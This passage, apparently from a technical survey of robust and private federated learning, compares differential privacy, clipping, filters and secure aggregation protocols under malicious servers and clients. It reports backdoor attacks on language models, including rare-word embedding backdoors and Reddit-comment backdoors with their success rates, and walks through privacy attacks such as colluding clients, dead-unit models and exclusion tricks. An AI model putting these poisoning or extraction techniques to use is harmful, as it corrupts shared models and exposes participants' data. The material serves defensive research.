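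This protection needs no filter and no assumption about how the attackers behave, so it holds even if they know the defence, adapt to it and coordinate. But ε has to cover a client's whole contribution over the entire training run. A guarantee for single records is of little use, because an attacker with 1,000 records counts as 1,000 participants. The limit also applies to honest clients. If only one hospital sees a rare disease, it can raise the probability that the model learns to recognise the disease by a factor of at most 1.65.

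The limit on attackers' influence also depends on who clips the updates and adds the noise. A trusted server clips each update and then adds the noise, so attackers can't avoid either step. In the local version, each client does both on its own device, so an attacker can skip them and send a vector of length 1,000. Their own noise still protects honest clients' privacy, but the limit on the attacker's influence is gone. Allouah and colleagues cite a result that local privacy and robustness do not interfere with each other if attackers can change only their data and the client software then adds the noise as usual. Malware on a phone can break that condition by changing what the phone sends.

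Under secure aggregation, the proofs of length described earlier can enforce clipping, but they do not show that a client has drawn its noise at random. A client that leaves out its share of the noise weakens everyone's privacy without being noticed.

### Clipping with a little noise

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested whether the clipping and noise used in client-level differential privacy would stop backdoors. Their backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it, but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

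A year later, Sun and colleagues reported more encouraging results on handwritten characters in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). Clipping alone considerably limited the backdoors known at the time, and adding a small amount of Gaussian noise helped further. This combination became known as "weak differential privacy", because the noise is too weak to give meaningful privacy. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker could design an update to fit within the clipping limit, or spread the attack over several rounds.

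*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated these experiments and extended them to text. On Reddit comments, clipping reduced the success rates of two backdoors to about 62% and 60%, and weak noise lowered them only five percentage points further, to 57% and 55%. The stronger noise of local differential privacy, with ε = 1.7, still left them at 45% and 43%. On a set of posts labelled by sentiment, the success rate was 43% with clipping and 35% with weak noise.

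Backdoors that use rare words are harder to stop. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), the attacker changes only the numbers that represent a few rare words in a language model. With limits chosen to preserve normal accuracy, clipping slowed the backdoor down but hardly reduced its final success rate. Weak noise did even less. Doubling the noise made the model noticeably worse at its main task, yet the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time. Clipping was similarly weak against rare inputs in Lycklama and colleagues' tests.

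These results don't contradict the calculation with e^(kε), because weak noise corresponds to such a large ε that the calculation gives no useful limit. Any evidence that weak noise offers protection has to come from experiments, and a new attack can overturn that evidence.

### Filter, then sum, then noise

A system that uses both a filter and noise should filter the updates first, add up the accepted ones and then add noise to the sum. The filter then works on updates without noise, and the noise only has to hide each client's contribution to the sum. A trusted server can do this, and so can several servers that run the filter on secret shares of the updates.

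The difficulty is working out how much noise to add. In a plain sum of clipped updates, one client can change only its own contribution, but when a filter compares clients, one client can also affect whether the server accepts other clients' updates.

Suppose five clients send 1, five send −1, and the filter keeps whichever group is larger. With an eleventh client, the filter keeps six values, and their sum is 6 if that client sends 1 or −6 if it sends −1. The client can therefore change the result by 12, but it could change a plain sum by only 2. A server that calibrates its noise to 2 would add a sixth of what it needs. With Laplace noise, the actual ε would then be 3 instead of the intended 0.5, which raises the factor e^ε from 1.65 to about 20.

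Xiang and colleagues point out that robust rules often have this kind of high sensitivity and that simply adding the required noise can prevent training from converging. Their server therefore mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy aggregate before applying the rule. If the new message makes up a tenth of the mixture, one client can move the result only a tenth as far, so the server needs only a tenth of the noise. Honest clients' messages are also scaled down to a tenth, but they tend to point the same way from round to round, so they add up while the noise partly cancels. Reusing the old aggregate doesn't reduce privacy, because the server has already published it.

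Chandran and colleagues use the right order in FLiPD but calibrate the noise incorrectly. They assume the largest change one client can cause is the width of their filter's acceptance range, which is four standard deviations of the clients' total distances. But if five clients send one update and five send another, all ten have the same total distance, so the standard deviation is zero and the servers add no noise.

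Anything else that a filter reveals, such as the trust scores in RFLPA or the distances in the two-server version of Krum, also needs to count towards ε. Noise in the aggregate does not protect these numbers.

A fixed limit on the length of each update is much easier to combine with noise. Whether an update passes depends only on that update, so a client can change the sum only by its own contribution.

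## Can one protocol face a bad server and bad clients at once?

A hospital that joins a shared training project may distrust both the company that runs the server and some of the other members. Protocols that promise protection against both differ in how far the server may go and in whether it may work with the malicious clients. This gives four threat models:

- The server is honest-but-curious and some clients are malicious, but they do not collude.
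- The server is honest-but-curious and colludes with the malicious clients.
- The server is malicious and the clients follow the protocol.
- The server is malicious and colludes with malicious clients.

Collusion between clients and the server can expose an honest client's update even if the server follows the protocol. Hou and colleagues point out that malicious clients can choose what they send so that the aggregate reveals more about another client. Suppose three honest clients hold 0, 4 and 9, and two malicious clients guess that one of these values is roughly 9, so they send 8 and 11. A filter that tolerates two malicious clients keeps the three values closest together, which are 8, 9 and 11, and the server learns their total, 28. The server can do little with the total alone, but if the attackers tell it what they sent, it can subtract 19 and get 9. The colluders have used the filter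 to turn a rough guess into an exact update, and no cryptography around the filter would have prevented it.

Armadillo and PriRoAgg allow a curious server to collude with a limited share of the clients. Several newer protocols go further by using more than one server. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses two, one of which may be malicious and collude with any number of clients. PRoVEFL (Kasyap and colleagues) aims for the same protection with two or more servers, as long as one is honest. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) divides the server's work among several "aggregators", fewer than a third of which may be malicious. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) places local "edge" servers between the clients and a central cloud server.

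| Protocol | Updates stay private against | The result is correct if | Defence against poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation of 2017, active version | A malicious server and a limited number of clients | No guarantee | None |
| PriRoAgg | A curious server and a limited share of clients | The server follows the protocol | Sign counting or an approximate geometric median |
| Armadillo | A curious server and a limited share of clients | The server follows the protocol | Limits on length and largest entry |
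| TIERSECAGG | Curious edge servers with fewer than half of their clients; a curious cloud acting alone | The cloud follows the protocol and enough shares are sound | Majority vote on signs |
| ELSA | One malicious server of two, with clients | Both servers follow the protocol | Limit on length |
| Del Pozzo and colleagues | Fewer than a third of the aggregators | Fewer than a third of the aggregators are malicious | None |
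| AlphaFL | One malicious server of two, with any number of clients | One server is honest; otherwise correct rounds may stop early | Limits on length and largest entry |
| PRoVEFL (as claimed) | All servers but one, with any number of clients | One server is honest; it stops the round if a check fails | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others |

### One protocol, two promises

Protocols that claim to protect against both a bad server and bad clients usually offer two guarantees that rest on different assumptions. Armadillo keeps updates private from an honest-but-curious server that pools its knowledge with some clients. Its robustness guarantee protects the server from malicious clients, but holds only if the server follows the protocol. If the server is malicious, Ma and colleagues promise neither privacy nor a correct sum.

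Their definition of privacy compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that collects the updates and releases only one sum. The adversary may ask this party to leave out some clients, as long as the total missing, including real dropouts, stays within a limit. With 1,000 clients, of whom up to 100 may be missing and 100 are corrupted, the adversary learns a single sum of at least 800 honest updates and can partly influence which ones are included.

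TIERSECAGG treats the edge server as honest-but-curious towards its clients but malicious towards the cloud. Joo and colleagues make these assumptions because service agreements bind the server's operator, while edge operators have no reason to trust one another. Each client sends its edge server protected shares of the signs of its update. The edge server learns only which sign has the majority for each parameter, and reports this vote to the cloud. The protocol limits the damage from a falsely reported vote but cannot always detect it. Joo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their threat model excludes an edge server that actively deceives its clients to extract their data, which is the attack that matters most to a hospital behind such a server.

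### When the server can publish anything

A malicious server that runs the whole protocol alone doesn't need to poison updates, because it can ignore them all and announce any model it likes, or stop responding. Armadillo's kind of robustness ensures that the server always obtains a correct sum, which doesn't help the clients in this case. With a single server, the most they can demand is the ability to detect a false result and refuse to use it.

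Verifiable aggregation provides this. In the earlier example of commitments, two clients published 12 and 6, whose product leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The server announces that their numbers add up to 7 and that their random numbers also add up to 7. Each client computes 2⁷ × 3⁷, divides by 23, gets the same remainder of 3 and accepts the total. If the server announces a total of 10 instead, the remainder is 1 and the client rejects it.

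Checking a plain sum in this way takes fairly little time and communication. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the single-server protocol VeriFL took 9.4 seconds for 20 clients with 100,000 parameters, and the parties together sent 19 megabytes. But a correct sum may contain poisoned updates. A server that controls a few clients can have them send whatever it wants to add to the model, and the sum will still pass the check. Kasyap and colleagues criticise earlier verifiable protocols for assuming that all updates are legitimate. PRoVEFL therefore also checks that the servers ran the filter correctly.

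A server can also do harm by choosing which clients to include. Del Pozzo and colleagues simulated 1,500 clients, half of them fast and half slow. The fast clients had only the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and the slow ones had only 5 to 9. A server that used the first updates to arrive produced a model that was about 50% accurate, because it had learned only half of the digits. When the server gave priority to the clients it had included least often, accuracy rose to 98%. Network delays caused the bias here, but a malicious server could cause it deliberately while still computing every sum correctly.

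### The power to exclude

Excluding clients also threatens privacy. If a server learns that three updates add up to 21, and that they add up to 12 without client 3, it can calculate that client 3 sent 9. Ordinary secure aggregation prevents this by giving the server only one sum per round. Protocols that remove cheating clients need stronger safeguards, because the server can legitimately leave a client out.

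In Armadillo, the server tells a committee of clients whose key shares to leave out of their totals. Suppose the committee has 1,000 members and 400 of their totals are enough to rebuild the sum of the keys. A malicious server could tell half of the members to exclude client 3 and the other half to include it. It could then rebuild the sum both with and without client 3's key, subtract to find that key, and decrypt client 3's update.

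Armadillo rules out this attack by assuming that the server follows the protocol. A higher threshold would also stop the attack, for the same reason that it stops a server from lying about dropouts in the 2017 protocol. If 100 of the 1,000 members collude with the server, any threshold above 550 is enough, as long as honest members answer only once. Armadillo's parameters allow a threshold of up to 700 if another 100 members may drop out.

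The filter's results can leak information too. In ELSA, the servers learn which updates exceeded the limit on length. If that limit depends on the honest clients' updates, an attacker with one server and several clients can send updates of different lengths, see which ones pass, and estimate the limit. Jiang and colleagues avoid this in AlphaFL by replacing each rejected update with zeros in a way that lets the servers learn how many updates passed but not which ones.

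This hides the verdicts on honest clients better than those on the attacker's own clients. A malicious client can put a distinctive number in an entry that honest updates hardly touch, such as the weight for a rare word. If the number shows up in the aggregate, the update passed. An attacker with several clients can still narrow down the limit this way.

### The same model twice

A protocol that releases one sum per round still releases many over a training run. Suppose a malicious server sends the same model to 100 clients in one round and to 99 of them in the next. If those 99 clients train on the same data in the same order, they send the same updates again, and the difference between the two sums is the missing client's update. If they choose their batches at random, their updates change a little and partly obscure the missing client's update, but the server can repeat the two rounds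 and average the differences.

Clients could refuse to train twice on the same model, but they would have to remember the models they have seen. Armadillo's clients keep no information from one aggregation to the next. Ma and colleagues point out that this preserves privacy if the adversary corrupts different clients in each round, though not if it switches clients during a round. Their proof covers each sum separately and does not limit what an adversary can learn by comparing sums.

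Differential privacy does limit this, but it requires more noise the more rounds a client takes part in. Del Pozzo and colleagues reduce the noise by spreading participation evenly among clients. By their formula, a client's updates count at most 21 times in 100 rounds if there are four aggregators, 1,000 clients of which 249 may crash, and 32 updates in each sum. Without that limit, a fast client's updates might count in all 100 rounds. The noise needed grows with the square root of the number of times a client's updates count, so 21 times requires less than half the noise that 100 would.

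### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a server can also isolate one update without excluding anyone, by sending different models to different clients. Many networks contain units that output the larger of 0 and a number s. If the server lowers a unit's bias so far that s is always negative, the unit always outputs 0, and its weights get zero gradient whatever data the client has.

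Suppose 99 clients receive a model with such dead units and one client receives a normal model. The 99 send zeros for the weights of these units, so the sum for those weights is exactly the last client's update. The masks cancel correctly, and the proof of secure aggregation still holds, because it does not guarantee that a sum hides an update when all the others are zero.

The clients can prevent this by comparing short fingerprints of their models before they reveal anything, or by deriving their masks from the model, so that the masks cancel only if everyone has the same model. Neither measure helps if the server sends everyone the same harmful model. Hou and colleagues cite similar active attacks when they argue that EIFFeL and RoFL, which both claim security against a malicious server, in effect protect only against a curious one.

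### Who counts towards the third?

Every protocol in the table limits how many parties may be corrupted. In Armadillo, dropouts and corrupted clients together must make up less than a third of the clients in a round, and the same limit applies to the committee.

Missing and false shares count towards the same limit because both use up spare shares. Joo and colleagues give the exact trade-off for their clients' shares. If there are 20 shares and any 10 correct ones can recover the result, an edge server can tolerate 10 missing shares, 5 false ones, or 2 false and 6 missing. A false share uses up two spares because the edge server must also work out which share is false, but it can already see which are missing.

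Armadillo also needs a larger committee as the combined percentage of corrupted and dropped-out members approaches the limit of one third. Each client hides the 256 numbers of its key together in one set of shares. If 10% of the committee is corrupted and 10% drops out, the committee needs at least 427 members. If 30% is corrupted and 3% drops out, it needs at least 3,658.

These limits offer little protection if the server can invent clients. If a project has 1,000 real clients and the server registers 2,000 of its own, two thirds are corrupted, and no protocol that relies on an honest majority protects the rest. Ma and colleagues assume a trustworthy register of keys, as earlier protocols did. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which describes a protocol for brain recordings, adds a precaution by having the server commit to the whole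 list of keys, so that it cannot show different lists to different clients. However, the server makes this commitment only after a registration phase that is assumed to be honest, and a commitment to a list of fake clients would still be valid.

A malicious server may not need many fake clients if it also chooses who takes part in each round. Suppose it controls 99 of 10,000 clients. A random round of 100 clients would usually include one or two of them. If the server picks the round itself, it can choose its own 99 and one hospital, then subtract the 99 known updates from the sum to get the hospital's update. Armadillo draws its committee at random in a way the server cannot steer, but leaves the choice of clients for each round to the training system. That is reasonable if the server is only curious, because such a server does choose at random.

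### Why the usual proof fails

Ma and colleagues had a technical reason for assuming a curious server, and it casts doubt on some earlier protocols. As with the 2017 protocol, a proof of privacy usually describes a forger, an algorithm that convincingly imitates the honest clients' messages from the sum alone. With a malicious server, the order of events makes this difficult:

1. The forger has to send a masked update for each honest client. It does not know the updates, so it sends random numbers, such as 76 for client 1.
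2. The server looks at these messages and only then settles which clients count as present.
3. The forger learns the sum for those clients and has to make its messages fit. Suppose client 1's message now has to turn into 5 when the server removes the mask. The mask must then be 71.
4. The mask is the output of a hash function, or something similar, applied to a secret seed. The proof treats this function as perfectly random and lets the forger choose any output that nobody has looked up yet. The forger therefore declares that the seed's output is 71. If the message had to turn into 9, it would declare 67.

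Input validation blocks the last step. A client now has to prove that its masked message contains an acceptable update, and therefore that it computed the mask correctly from the seed. To do this, it sends a commitment to the mask with the message. The forger has to commit in step 1, before it knows which mask it will need, and if it commits to 71, it cannot change the mask to 67 later.

On these grounds, Ma and colleagues dispute the claims that RoFL and ACORN-detect protect privacy against a malicious server. They add that neither paper gave a formal proof. They do not show how a malicious server could extract an update from either protocol, so their objection is to the evidence for the claims. The dispute is unresolved, and in 2026 Kasyap and colleagues still listed ACORN, but not RoFL, as secure against a malicious server.

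The argument also applies only to protocols that expand a short seed into a long mask and prove they did so correctly. Ma and colleagues say that other protocols may be secure against a malicious server. A commitment scheme with special properties might make the proof work. A client could also avoid the problem by splitting its whole update into shares instead of masking it, but it would have to send far more data.

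### Two servers, one of them malicious

AlphaFL takes roughly this second approach. Each client splits its entire update between two servers, which jointly check its length and largest entry. To stop a malicious server from changing its shares, AlphaFL attaches a tag m = α × x to every shared value x, where neither server knows the key α.

In arithmetic modulo 101, if the key α is 37 and the value x is 5, the tag is αx = 185, which reduces to 84. If a server adds 1 to its share of x, the value becomes 6 and the matching tag would be 222, which reduces to 20. To pass the check, the server would have to add 37 to its share of the tag, but it does not know α. With AlphaFL's much larger keys, the chance of getting a false value past the check is at most about one in 10¹⁷.

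Creating the tags is the difficult part. In a low-overhead version, the client learns α and computes the tags itself. This is safe if the client and the servers do not collude, but a malicious client can give α to a malicious server, which can then alter anything. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in MP-SPDZ, a software library for multi-party computation. Its existing method was secure if clients and servers acted separately, but a client and a server working together could calculate the honest server's part of the key.

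Their slower version creates the tags without revealing α to anyone, and they prove that it is secure even when one server and any number of clients collude. With 20 clients and 100,000 parameters, ELSA took 2.2 seconds, the faster version 3.6 seconds and the slower version 56 seconds. ELSA and the faster version each used about 1.6 gigabytes of data. The slower version used 65 gigabytes, or more than 3 gigabytes per client for an update of 0.4 megabytes. These figures leave out preparatory work, and the test network was very fast. The paper's headline figure of 25% to 79% more time than ELSA applies only to the faster version.

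AlphaFL guarantees that an honest server will not accept a false result, but any corrupted party can stop a round, so a single persistent attacker could prevent training. If both servers are corrupted, AlphaFL offers no protection.

The filter is also weaker than the cryptography around it. AlphaFL's servers accept an update only if it is shorter than the mean length in that round, and two attackers can exploit this rule together. Suppose eight honest clients send updates of length 1, one attacker sends 1,000 and another sends 100. The mean is 110.8, so the servers reject the first attacker's update but accept the second's, which is a hundred times as long as an honest one. The median would have been 1. The separate limit on entries helps little, because in the tests it only required each entry to fit into 32 bits. Jiang and colleagues left the choice of a better limit to other research and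 did not test AlphaFL against poisoning. A version last revised in June 2026 adds further security analysis and longer proofs, but these concern the cryptography, not the filter.

### Many servers, one of them honest

PRoVEFL supports stronger filters, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The servers share a decryption key, so they can decrypt something only if all of them agree. Together they create a random positive number r in encrypted form, so that nobody knows r. Each client uses the encrypted r to compute an encryption of its update multiplied by r. To sort the clients' values, the servers subtract them from one another under encryption and decrypt the differences. The differences are still multiplied by r, but because r is positive, their signs give the right order. The servers check each other's results against the clients' commitments, and an honest server refuses to help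 with decryption if a check fails.

The reported computation and communication are low with a simple limit on the largest entry. In a test with 200 clients, two servers and 500,000 parameters, each client computed for 0.73 seconds and sent 20 megabytes. The stronger filters needed more communication. For 200 clients and only 100,000 parameters, it came to 0.5 gigabytes with FLTrust, 5.9 with the trimmed mean and 26 with Krum.

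However, the protocol as Kasyap and colleagues describe it does not keep the updates private. To commit to a number u, a client publishes gᵘ, without the random factor that a Pedersen commitment includes. With g = 2 and a modulus of 23, a client that commits to 3 publishes 8, and anyone can recover the 3 by trying 2¹, 2² and 2³ until the result matches. A large modulus makes this search infeasible only if u could take a very large range of values. If the client rounds each entry to 16 bits, there are only 65,536 possibilities, and one table of gᵘ for each possible u is enough to read every entry of every update. Adding a random factor would fix this, but the servers' checks would also have to change.

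Collusion can also reveal r. If a malicious client tells the server its own update, a server that sees that update multiplied by r can divide to find r. Kasyap and colleagues recognise this and add a random number to each decrypted value. This number must be small enough not to change the order of the clients, so it prevents the server from finding r exactly but still allows a close estimate. Suppose r is a million, updates differ by at least 0.01, and the added number is below 5,000. If two colluding clients know that their values differ by 5, the server sees a number between 5,000,000 and 5,005,000. It can then estimate r to within 1,000, which is accurate enough to recover an honest client's value to within about 0.01.

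### Malicious servers and honest clients

Del Pozzo and colleagues defend more thoroughly against malicious servers by dropping the defence against malicious clients. They assume that clients may be curious or crash but always follow the protocol. In each round, a public function assigns every client to one aggregator, which coordinates the group of clients assigned to it. Each client masks its update and splits the mask among all the aggregators. The aggregators help the coordinator remove the masks only from a sum over a set number of clients, 32 in the main timing tests. The groups never overlap within a round, so subtracting one group's sum from another does not isolate any client's update.

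A malicious coordinator might still request two sums for its own group that differ by one client. Suppose one of four aggregators is malicious and recovering a sum takes three shares. The malicious aggregator can contribute to both sums, but each sum also needs two honest aggregators, and there are only three. If each honest aggregator contributes to only one sum per group, the second request fails. With three aggregators and a threshold of two, each sum would need only one honest aggregator, and the attack would work. This is why fewer than a third of the aggregators may be malicious.

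The aggregators also sign each new model after checking that it follows from the clients' commitments. With four aggregators, a model needs three signatures, at least two of them from honest aggregators. Clients in different groups may receive slightly different models, because the aggregators do not wait for everyone to agree, but no coordinator can send a fabricated model with dead units. The protocol keeps working if a malicious aggregator stops responding, which neither AlphaFL nor PRoVEFL guarantees. The extra work for clients takes about a tenth of their training time when they have a lot of data.

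A poisoned update passes through all of this unchanged and ends up in a model with valid signatures. The aggregators could look for poisoned updates by comparing the groups' sums, as *CQSA* does with its small clusters, but groups of 32 are large for this. If 2% of the clients were malicious, almost half of the sums would contain at least one poisoned update.
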